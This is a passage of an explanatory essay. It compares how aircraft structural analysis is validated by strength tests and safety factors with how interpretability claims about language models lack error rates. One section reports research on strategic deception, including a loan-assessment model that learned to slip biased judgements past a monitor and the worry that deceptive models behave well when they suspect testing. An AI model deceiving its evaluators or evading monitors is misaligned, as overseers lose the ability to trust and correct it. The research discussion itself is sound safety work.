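| Non-critical | 1.5 | Surface, by eye and with penetrating liquid | None |
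| Non-critical | 2.0 | Surface, by eye only | None |

These factors multiply the usual 1.5, so a non-critical casting that inspectors have only looked at must be strong enough to carry 3.0 times its limit load. Inspection with X-rays and penetrating liquid can reduce that requirement to 1.875 times, and strength tests and coupons can reduce it to 1.5.

For critical castings, a manufacturer can test either one casting to 2.25 times limit load or three to 1.875 times. The higher load compensates for testing fewer castings. To use a factor of 1.0, the manufacturer must show that castings of that design, from that foundry and process, vary no more in their material properties than similar metal that has been rolled or forged. It must then keep testing coupons from production castings to confirm this remains true.

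Critical castings, however, need the same inspections at every level. The rule lets a manufacturer make up for some missing tests with extra strength, but it still requires inspecting each casting for flaws, including by X-ray.

### Material corrections in strength tests

A different factor of 1.15 applies to test loads. A test specimen may be made of stronger metal than the next aircraft off the production line. Analysis accounts for this by using A-basis or B-basis strengths, but a test by itself shows only what one specimen could carry. Section 25.307(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires certain test results to be corrected for material strength.

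*Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US regulator, the FAA, explains when structural tests need a correction. The correction dates from 1970 and applies when a manufacturer relies on tests alone to prove flight structure with only one load path. For metal parts, the manufacturer may multiply the limit and ultimate flight loads in the test by 1.15 instead of working out a correction by analysis. Structure with several load paths needs no correction.

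If the joint in the earlier example were metal, formed the only path for a flight load and had no supporting analysis, it would have to survive 172.5 on the test rig. The requirement for an untested joint is the same number because the fitting factor allows for error in a calculation that no test has confirmed. Here the extra margin comes from the material correction, which allows for the tested joint being stronger than later copies. If one joint survives 172.5, a copy made from metal up to 13% weaker should still carry the ultimate load of 150.

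## How wrong structural analysis has proved in tests

Engineers can measure the error in a structural analysis by calculating the load at which a wing should break, loading a real wing on a test rig, and comparing the two. Neither the load factor nor the fitting factor came from such measurements. Airliner certification uses these comparisons to show where analysis is reliable enough to replace a test, as section 25.307(a) of the US rules requires. The FAA says the basic intent of that rule has not changed since the early 1940s.

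### When analysis counts as reliable

The FAA acknowledges in its non-binding guidance that proving an airliner by tests alone is usually impractical, so much of the evidence has to come from calculation. It trusts standard engineering formulas where loads follow a well-defined path through the structure, if engineers understand the formulas' limits. But it considers finite element models of complex structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. A full-scale specimen has the dimensions of the real part, which can be smaller than a complete airframe.

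The amount of testing depends partly on how new the structure is:

| Class of structure | Comparison with structures tested earlier | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different design, load paths or materials | Analysis, with new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Similar or comparable design and materials | Analysis validated by earlier tests, with limited new tests |
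| Derivative/similar | Nearly identical design, stress levels and materials | Analysis supported by earlier tests |

The original tests may be enough if a manufacturer makes an aircraft heavier and thickens some parts and fasteners to match, but leaves the layout and materials largely unchanged. If it changes the rib spacing, and the finite element model needs extensive changes as a result, the FAA may expect more tests. A manufacturer must justify putting a structure in either of the two less demanding classes, for example by showing how far the structure's stresses exceed those reached in earlier tests. The consequences of a failure also affect how much testing is needed.

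Engineers test even a new wing to ultimate load in only a few load conditions, because such tests often bend the specimen permanently. One test can combine several load cases, each critical for a different section of the structure. For the other conditions, engineers rely on analysis, which they check against measurements at limit load.

A test can also show that the analysis was wrong when the wing passes. In its guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to find out why measurements don't match predictions, whether or not the specimen broke below ultimate load. Manufacturers must therefore have many pairs of predicted and measured values, the data needed to calculate an error rate. The FAA doesn't ask them in the guidance to pool or publish the results.

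### A third of the wings

One old British review pooled the results of ten years of major strength tests on 24 wing systems and ten fuselages. It found that a third of the wing systems were seriously understrength as originally designed. The reviewer was almost certainly P. B. Walker of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government research centre. Walker's *Aircraft Strength Testing* (1956) cites his own *Records of Major Strength Tests*, dated July 1949 and published in 1954, which fits the description.

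The reviewer counted a third of the 24 wings, or eight, as seriously weak. If the 24 were a random sample of the designs of the time, the 95% range for the true share would be roughly 16% to 55%. Serious weakness is harder to excuse than a slight shortfall, which is sometimes to be expected even from a good method. If designers aimed exactly at the required strength and their errors were as often safe as unsafe, about half their wings would come out slightly weak.

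The count shows that a designer's calculation was not enough by itself to establish that a new wing was safe, and the reviewer concluded that wing and fuselage tests were essential for every new type. But the count doesn't distinguish a calculation that was off by 10% from one that was off by 40%, or mistakes in analysis from poor workmanship or weak metal in the specimen.

Most of the understrength aircraft needed only local strengthening to reach the required standard. This suggests the designers had usually got most of the structure right but missed a few weak places. The reviewer thought this was important for design efficiency, presumably because reinforcing the place that broke adds less weight than making the whole wing stronger in advance.

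### Scatter between copies

*The Structural Reliability of Airframes* (Freudenthal and Payne, 1964) collected a larger set of strength tests, but compared each result with the average for its group rather than with a predicted strength. The 170 results fell into 19 groups, each covering one type of structure under one type of loading. The structures included tailplanes from the Typhoon and the Whitley, two British military aircraft, wing panels from Convair, and fuselage frames from Douglas. The typical scatter was about 5.6%, ranging from about 1% to 10% in individual groups, and results far from the average were more common than in a bell curve.

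Freudenthal and Payne's 5.6% measures the scatter in strength between copies of the same structure, not the error in structural analysis. If a designer had overestimated the strength of the Whitley's tailplane by 20%, the scatter would have been the same.

Their calculations show why an error in the average matters so much. In one, for gusts on airline routes, an aircraft with a factor of 1.25 was about 12 times more likely to fail in a given gust than one with a factor of 1.5. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.25 has the same effect as making every aircraft in the fleet 17% weaker than designed. By contrast, they found that differences in strength between copies of a structure, at the level manufacturers were achieving, should not seriously increase the risk. Most of the failures they predicted involved structures of ordinary strength that met extreme loads.

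Freudenthal and Payne also compared their predictions with service records. British and American airliners had suffered 20 failures from overload in about 66 million flying hours, or roughly three per ten million, and they judged the agreement very good. But they had assumed that an aircraft's average strength equals the required strength, because types tested to destruction usually exceeded the requirement by a negligible margin. In effect, the model covers aircraft only after tests have exposed any serious weakness and the manufacturer has corrected it, so its agreement with the records doesn't show that the original analyses were accurate.

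### How far the old figures apply

The designers of those 24 wings did not have finite element programs, so the proportion found seriously weak when first tested, a third, may not hold for today's wings. But better methods may not have solved the problem. Walker argued in 1956 that the great advances in structural theory should in principle have reduced the need for strength tests, but in practice had not, because aircraft structures kept changing to suit new roles and customers kept demanding lighter ones without any loss of safety. Either pressure can cancel out an improvement in analysis, because engineers use the better method on a less familiar design or to remove weight that used to make up for their mistakes.

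Recent evidence is thinner and consists mostly of individual cases. For example, Aerospace Testing International reports that Boeing's computer models had not predicted the damage where the 787's wing joins the body. Such a case shows that large errors still happen, but not how often. Calculating the error rate would require counting successful predictions too, and manufacturers don't seem to have published such a count for modern airliners.

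The closest figure to a current rate is an estimate that engineers from Boeing and Airbus gave privately to Matsumura, Haftka and Kim. *Contribution of Building-Block Test to Discover Unexpected Failure Modes* reports it as about one unexpected failure mode for every 100 structural elements, such as joints and stiffened panels. The estimate is expert judgement, with no published tally behind it. If it is right and the elements are independent, an aircraft with 100 different elements has a 63% chance of having at least one unexpected failure mode.

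### What the probability models assume

With so few measurements, researchers have turned to simulation. In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka used a simple model of a representative structure to estimate how much each safety measure contributes. With the factor of 1.5 alone, they put the probability of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Adding conservative material strengths and a certification test lowered it to about 1 in 10 million. Airliner structures fail even less often, and Acar and colleagues suggest that cautious load requirements and redundant structure may account for the difference.

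The first of those figures is evidence that a safety factor of 1.5 does not make an aircraft safe by itself. However, all of the figures depend on how large the researchers assumed the errors to be. Acar and colleagues chose error ranges from experience, and in their related 2010 model they set the error in predicting stresses to zero because they assumed that aircraft companies can predict stresses very accurately. They also found no published data on how companies redesign a part after a disappointing test, so they made up a common-sense rule that parts got thicker if the tests lowered the design strength by more than 2%, and thinner if the tests raised it by more than 5%.

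Such assumptions are acceptable in a study that compares one safety measure with another, but they make "1 in 10 million" a result of the model rather than a measured failure rate. If real errors sometimes fall well outside the assumed ranges, the true probability could be much higher.

The models are more convincing about when tests help. Suppose one design in ten is too weak to carry its ultimate load because of a mistake in the analysis. Every aircraft of that type has the same weakness, so an accurate test that breaks a single specimen will reveal it. Now suppose all the designs are sound, but one aircraft in ten is built too weak because the metal or the workmanship varies. A single specimen has a 90% chance of passing, and after it passes, one aircraft in ten is still too weak.

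Real aircraft types have both problems. Acar and colleagues found that certification tests help most when shared errors make up most of the uncertainty. The tests also help more when safety factors are low, probably because a high factor already makes many faulty designs safe, leaving less risk for the test to remove.

### An error outside the expected range

Matsumura and colleagues looked at what happens when a designer's error range is wrong. In their example, a designer calculates the stress in a part as 80 and expects to be within 10% of the truth. The true stress is 100, so the calculation is 20% too low, perhaps because the designer overlooked some aspect of the structure's behavior. The part's strength averages 115 and scatters by 9%, while the stress scatters by 5% because of manufacturing. They give the designer's estimate of the probability of failure as 0.03 and the true probability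 as 0.25.

Those two figures don't quite follow from the inputs. The average strength exceeds the true average stress by 15, and the combined scatter of the two is

√(10.35² + 5²) = 11.5

so failure requires the gap to close by 1.3 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.10. The same calculation for the designer's expected range gives about 0.002. On these numbers the designer is wrong by a factor of about 50 rather than 8, which only strengthens the argument. The designer did allow for error, and the calculation of risk was still badly wrong because the allowance was too small.

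Matsumura and colleagues then simulated 1,000 designers working on the same structure with a safety factor of 1.4. All of them made ordinary errors of up to 10% in several steps, and 100 of them also underestimated the stress by 25%. The researchers assumed this one-in-ten share, basing it loosely on the Boeing and Airbus engineers' estimate. The designs then went through the later stages of building-block testing, in which engineers work up from small pieces to large assemblies because problems in small pieces are easier to understand and cheaper to fix. Each designer tested three copies of a structural element, and the weakest had to carry its ultimate load. Designs that passed went on to one test of the assembled structure.

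| Stage | Designs with the 25% error | Other designs | Average lifetime probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 1 in 170,000 |
| After the element tests | 2 | 638 | 1 in 14 million |
| After the assembled test | 1 | 608 | 1 in 13 million |

The element tests caught 98 of the 100 badly flawed designs, a miss rate of 2%. They caught so many because the safety factor doesn't protect a specimen in an ultimate-load test. A specimen designed for 1.4 times limit load has to carry that full load, so its only reserve is the cautious value used for material strength, which was about 19% in this simulation. A 25% error exceeds that reserve, so a typical flawed specimen would break at about 89% of the test load.

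The same severity also caused 262 of the 900 other designs to fail. If all of these count as false alarms, the false-positive rate is 29%, although ordinary errors had left some of the designs somewhat too thin. Manufacturers accept such failures because redesigning a panel costs far less than losing an aircraft.

Smaller flaws were harder to catch. When Matsumura and colleagues reduced the unexpected error to 10%, many of the flawed designs passed, but their probability of failure was so low that it hardly mattered. With a 30% error, the tests caught all or nearly all of the flawed designs. The most dangerous designs were therefore the easiest to detect, because strength tests apply the load that would cause the failure. This may not be true of other kinds of test.

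In this simulation, the designers ignored unexpected failure modes and still put the average probability of failure at about 1 in 22,000, much higher than the true average. This complicates the paper's claim that ignoring such failure modes makes an estimate too optimistic by orders of magnitude. The designers' estimate was high because they had allowed for the full range of every ordinary error, which more than covered the flaws they knew nothing about. A designer who assumed narrow ranges would not have had that protection.

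The simulation's assumptions also favor the tests. It contains only one representative element, and the large error is always in the stress calculation, where breaking that element will expose it. It includes no failures caused by elements interacting in the assembled structure, so testing that structure can reveal little more. The simulation also assumes that a test applies the intended load to within 1%. If engineers test the wrong load case, or a failure needs a condition that the laboratory doesn't reproduce, the specimen can pass and the error will remain.

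### Calibrating the factors

Civil engineers have gone further than aircraft engineers in basing their factors on data. Since the late 1970s they have increasingly replaced a single safety factor with load and resistance factor design, in which uncertain loads get larger factors than predictable ones, and each type of failure has its own reduction in strength. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, argue that aerospace engineers should study and adopt it. The basic requirement is

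φ × *R* ≥ γ₁*Q*₁ + γ₂*Q*₂ + …

where *R* is the calculated strength, each *Q* is a load, φ is a factor below one, and each γ is a load factor. In one of the standard combinations for American buildings, the weight of the structure has a factor of 1.2 and the load on the floors has a factor of 1.6. A steel member that carries 100 units of the first and 50 of the second must therefore resist 200. For stretching under tension φ is 0.90, so the calculated strength must be at least 222. For tearing apart φ is 0.75, and the calculated strength must be at least 267.

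Committees chose these factors by aiming for a target level of reliability, which they measured with an index:

β = ln(*R*ₘ ÷ *Q*ₘ) ÷ √(*V*_R² + *V*_Q²)

Here *R*ₘ and *Q*ₘ are the average strength and load, and the two *V*'s are their uncertainties as fractions of those averages. For steel buildings the targets were 3.0 for members and 4.5 for the connectors that join them. If strength is uncertain by 10% and load by 20%, a member's average strength must be 1.96 times its average load to reach 3.0. If strength is also uncertain by 20%, the ratio must rise to 2.34. The aircraft factor of 1.5 has no such direct link between how much engineers know and how much extra strength they have to provide.

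Such a link takes a lot of work to establish. Larsen and Raju write that the research took seven years for steel buildings and reportedly a decade for offshore platforms. Even then, the committees matched the new factors to the reliability of existing buildings, which they assumed were already safe and economical, instead of deriving an acceptable level of risk from first principles.

The US Air Force looked into a reliability-based system for aircraft strength in the early 1970s. *Implementation Studies for a Reliability-Based Static Strength Criteria System*, written for the Air Force by Campion, Campbell and Chapman, engineers at Lockheed-Georgia, concluded that there was not enough data to introduce the system soon. The engineers recommended starting with comparisons of the relative reliability of different components, which would at least let engineers become familiar with the method.

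Larsen and Raju think aerospace practice is already close to load and resistance factor design, since engineers use statistical material strengths and, for spacecraft, often statistical loads. The missing step is to choose a target and calibrate all the factors together to meet it. The target they describe, however, is for "error free structures", so the calibration can allow for known scatter and for formulas of known accuracy but not for a failure mode the designer overlooks. Finding that mistake still depends on a test.

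## Why an interpretability finding comes without an error rate

An engineer can check a calculated breaking load by breaking the part, but a researcher who claims that a feature in a language model represents deception has no equally decisive test. Researchers have not agreed on a measurement that would show such a claim to be false, so nobody can count how often these claims are wrong.

Interpretability findings come without an error rate because of four problems. The claim may not define the quantity the researcher is estimating. Several explanations may fit the model's behaviour equally well. The true answer may be unknown in an ordinary model. The claim may also leave open which prompts and models it covers.

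### What the claim measures

The claim that a feature "represents" deception can mean that a probe can detect deception from the feature, that changing the feature makes the model more or less deceptive, or that the feature responds only to deception. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so an error rate for one is weak evidence about the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists four ways interpretability findings fail, including a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made.

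Researchers can express a circuit's role in a behaviour as a percentage, but different measures can contradict each other. Barez and colleagues define a circuit's necessity as the share of the model's performance lost when researchers disable the circuit, and its sufficiency as the share that remains when they disable everything else. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the same behaviour, and either can produce it alone. Each route then has a sufficiency of 100% and a necessity of 0%. Whether the first route counts as "responsible" for the behaviour depends on which measure the researcher chose.

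Another common measure can give figures that are hard to interpret at all. Researchers copy a circuit's activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another, and calculate how much of the difference in behaviour comes with them:

recovery = (score after copying − original score) ÷ (target score − original score)

If the original score is 0.50, the target is 0.52 and copying raises the score to 0.56, the circuit has "recovered" 300% of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that values can go far above 100% or below zero, that their proposed measures are not uniquely correct, and that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.

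Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit that matches the model, but "smallest" has several definitions too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates four of them with a toy network of six components. The network combines their outputs by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With inputs *a* and *b*, the components compute *b*, *a*, *a*, *a* XOR *b*, *a* XOR *b*, and 0. The repeated terms cancel, so the network's output always equals *b*.

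| Definition of a minimal circuit | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| At least one component is indispensable | Components 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Removing any single component breaks the circuit | Components 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | Components 2 and 4 | 2 |
| No smaller circuit works | Component 1 | 1 |

All four circuits match the network on every possible input. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of open problems in statistics, finds no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

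### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Agreeing on a definition would sometimes still leave more than one answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the explanation of a network is identifiable in the same sense. They tested this on networks small enough to check the candidate explanations one by one.

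One of their networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Explaining the network requires identifying the simpler logical steps it uses and the neurons that carry them out. For example, the network might compute "*a* or *b*, but not both", or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

The researchers ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that made no mistakes on the validation data. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

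The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that might implement their intermediate steps. They tested for matches causally, by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the two gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

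Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700.

These counts probably overstate the number of distinct explanations. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and some of the circuits may differ by only one or two connections. But the causal test also accepted two different algorithms for the same network, and that result is harder to dismiss.

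It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models could differ, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

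Circuit error, the usual score for a circuit, is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree. Non-identifiability makes it a poor measure of whether the explanation is right. All 85 circuits have a circuit error of zero. If only one of them were the true mechanism, a method that chose among them at random would be wrong 84 times out of 85, but the circuit error would be zero every time.

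Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. That is reasonable as long as the model stays within the conditions used to test the explanation. Two stress analyses can give the same breaking load for a wing but different paths for the load through it, and the difference matters when a designer moves a rib. Similarly, new prompts can expose the difference between two explanations of a model, as with the neuron for doctors or men. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments.

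### No agreed cases of deception

Calculating the hypothetical deception probe's error rates required knowing which replies were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack reliable labels for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Safety researchers worry most about this kind of deception because a system capable of it might also deceive the people testing it.

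Behaviour that looks deceptive can have a simpler cause. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare it with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may understand what its owner will believe, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might have learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely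 but say that further investigation is needed to find out. Until then, if a deception detector did not flag the model, nobody would know whether it had missed a case of deception or been correct.

Researchers often get a model to lie by putting it in a fictional scenario, but the model may only be playing a part. A prompt can also appear to change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere could be honest.

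Disputed labels can change an error rate considerably. The hypothetical probe caught 40 of 50 deceptive replies, a miss rate of 20%. If 20 of the 40 turned out to be role-play, the probe would have missed 10 of 30 deceptive replies, a miss rate of 33%. The false-positive rate would rise from 10% to 12%, although the probe and the replies were the same.

Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, which avoids judging its intentions but still requires knowing its beliefs. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues considered sound for the models of late 2025 but possibly not for later ones. They could also deliberately train a model to behave deceptively, though its motives might remain just as unclear. Smith and colleagues expect all of these approaches to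 help but doubt they are enough.

Many properties are much easier to label. Anyone can check whether a text is in French, so a probe for French can have an ordinary error rate. The problem is worst for claims about beliefs and intentions, and safety evidence would depend on some of those claims.

### Which prompts and which models

The material values in Castillo's reports apply to fabric made to a written specification, while interpretability claims often don't specify which inputs they apply to. A circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*), but researchers seldom report its uncertainty.

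Experiments by Hadad and colleagues on image-recognition networks show how much the choice of inputs can matter. The usual way to find a circuit is to keep removing components as long as the rest gives nearly the same output as the full model on a sample of images. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a method that uses a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about every input within a region. The verifier had to prove that the circuit stayed close to the model for all slightly altered versions of the images. They produced about 100 circuits with each method on each of four standard benchmarks:

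| Benchmark | Sample-based circuits that held for every small alteration | Average time, sample-based | Average time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 2,971 seconds |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 991 seconds |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 612 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 180 seconds |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, more than half of the sample-based circuits failed somewhere very close to the images the researchers had used to find them. All the circuits from the proof-based method held, as the method guaranteed, and they were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 components on CIFAR-10 instead of 16.

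This standard is strict, because a single bad alteration fails a circuit that matches the model almost everywhere else. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen images. But because the region and the tolerance are both stated, the percentages have a clear meaning. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

Researchers should also specify which models a claim covers. Training the same design again from a different random starting point produces different weights, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another.

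### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a model to prove that its accuracy cannot be below a certain level. Their method does not require first proving that the explanation is the only correct one.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model started from a different point, and they worked out how one of them did the task. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, then copies the number with the most weight. Measurements on the other models supported the same account.

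The simplest proof is to run a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences, which gives its exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. Knowing how the model works allows shortcuts. To show that it handles 5, 20, 40, 13 correctly, one can check simpler sequences such as 5, 5, 40, 13 and 20, 20, 40, 13, which keep the largest number and the last one. If the model gets all the relevant simpler sequences right, the mathematics of attention guarantees that it gets the original right too.

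Shorter proofs group many cases together and assume the worst about any detail they leave out. These are the average results for three of the 102 proof strategies:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the simpler sequences and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |

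The models are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a tension between a tight bound and a compact proof. A better explanation should give a higher guarantee for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among proofs that relied on the same simplification, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that the simplification fitted better.

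A mistake in the explanation can't make the guarantee too high, because the proof has to hold for the model's actual weights. If the researchers misunderstand part of the model, they end up with a weaker guarantee or a longer proof. In aircraft design, however, overestimating a part's strength makes the calculated safety margin too high.

However, the method needs a precise definition of success and a stated set of inputs, which are available for a task like "output the largest of four numbers" but not for "do not deceive the user." Two different explanations could also give the same guarantee, so a compact proof is stronger evidence about the model's performance than about which explanation is true.

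Worst-case assumptions weaken the guarantee more as models grow. Suppose one part of a model adds 0 or 10 points to the correct answer, depending on the input, and another part always brings the total to 10. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues found a way to reduce this kind of loss, which raised their guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%. When they approximated several of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was large enough to make the guarantee useless.

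Later work has made progress on some of this. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds from a more detailed explanation of networks that perform a type of abstract algebra, with no increase in the length of the proof. But someone had to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task. The 2026 paper sets out a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared set of features. The recipe bounds the error one layer at a time:

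error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + δ

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and δ is the new error from describing that layer with features. If *K* is 2 and δ is 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23. If errors merely added up, it would be 0.10.

The researchers tried this on a small language model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for individual layers of one type but not for the whole model. Part of δ comes from features that affect the same neuron, so they trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in a single feature. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the layer they examined most closely, these crosscoders preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes a useful bound more plausible, but they still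 describe the method as impractical for large models.

### Exploration and safety evidence

Some findings don't need an error rate. Barez and colleagues report that researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A few clear examples were enough to show that such neurons existed, and demanding a miss rate first would have delayed the discovery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for statistical tests because interpretability methods can find plausible structure in random networks, but it exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

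Researchers can also judge a finding by its results. Lee and colleagues describe a project called Sieve, in which researchers strengthened features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and the model got better at tasks that needed them. The researchers could measure this improvement directly, so how often their method mislabels features was a secondary question.

Some safety conclusions depend on the interpretability finding itself. For example, a developer might argue that a model is honest because a deception feature stayed inactive during testing. The developer would have little need for the feature if the model's outputs could settle the question. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that developers can measure flattery from behaviour and reduce it with ordinary training, whereas a strategically deceptive model might behave well whenever its inputs suggested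 a test. The argument for honesty therefore depends on how often the feature stays inactive when the model is being deceptive. If nobody has measured that miss rate, it could be 5% or 95%.

Much the same distinction applies in aircraft certification. Engineers may explore a design with any method, but they need a proven method to certify it by analysis alone.

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to become a form of model evaluation, which they argue would require its claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate probes as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible. These ratings are judgements in a position paper, not measured scores. Prediction is the most useful of the three standards for safety evidence, because everyone can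 see when a prediction about new inputs fails. Barez and colleagues propose a simple test in which people predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation. If they are right 75% of the time with it and 60% without it, the explanation has added 15 percentage points to their accuracy.

Exploratory findings can become safety evidence without anyone retesting them. Maleki and colleagues warn that many current findings rest on a few examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises concerns about cherry-picking. They suggest that statisticians develop tests for researchers who screen thousands of neurons at once. If researchers screen 10,000 neurons for a property that none of them has, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 500. Lowering the rate to 0.0005% per neuron would keep the chance of any false positive to 5% or less. Maleki and colleagues also propose a measure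 of how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, similar to the share of variance that a regression explains.

Corrections for multiple tests deal with chance, so they would not help to choose among the 85 perfect circuits for XOR. When several explanations fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, along with the inputs they cover and the alternatives that remain open. Some of its recommended checks require few resources, even on large models. However, Barez and colleagues warn that a full evaluation on all their measures, including studies with human participants, could be too expensive for large projects. This is a practical reason to concentrate the most demanding tests on findings that someone intends to use as safety evidence.

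## False findings measured by repeated runs and random controls

Researchers can test an interpretability method even when nobody knows the right answer. They can measure how unstable it is by repeating the analysis with different prompts or a different random start and seeing whether the finding comes back. They can also measure its false positives with random controls, by applying the method where there is nothing to find and counting how often it still reports something.

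### Circuits from resampled prompts

Researchers usually begin a search for a circuit by scoring every connection, or edge, between a model's components. Suppose a model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible date. Researchers run it on that prompt and on a corrupted version that gives no useful starting year. They then rerun the original prompt, replacing the signal on one edge with the signal from the corrupted run. The change in the model's output is the edge's score for that prompt.

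The score is exact for a single pair of prompts. But a circuit is supposed to explain the behaviour on all prompts of a certain kind, so researchers average the scores over a sample and keep the edges with the highest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured how much the resulting circuit depends on the sample.

In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for such tests, the exact score of a typical edge varied from prompt to prompt by about half its mean. Exact scores are slow to compute, so most searches use a faster approximation, and those approximate scores often varied by more than their mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would still leave such a score uncertain by 10% or more. Since the search either keeps an edge or drops it, a small shift in a score near the cut-off changes the circuit.

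To see how much the circuits changed, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, so that each dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. They ran the whole search on each dataset, for three simple language tasks and three models, and also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either.

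| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two 20-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.56 share about 14 edges. Oddly, resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording even though individual edges vary with the sample. But the rows are not strictly comparable, because one of the three tasks had no paraphrased prompts.

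The search settings could matter even more than the prompts. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The overlap fell as low as 0.09 on the task with the years and 0.07 on a task in which the model must work out who received a gift, but it never fell below 0.53 on a task that tests subject-verb agreement.

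The circuits with the lowest overlap matched the full model poorly. The seven for the gift task had three to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. Two circuits that both miss most of a behaviour may well have little in common, so these results are weaker evidence about circuits that work.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report the average overlap, and how much the circuit error varies, over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively propose a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable; their own average was 0.56. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and to show how the circuit changes when the prompts are corrupted more or less strongly. Other work tries to remove the instability instead of reporting it. *Certified Circuits* (2026), for example, describes circuits that are guaranteed to be stable when the examples that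 define a concept change.

### When different circuits do the same job

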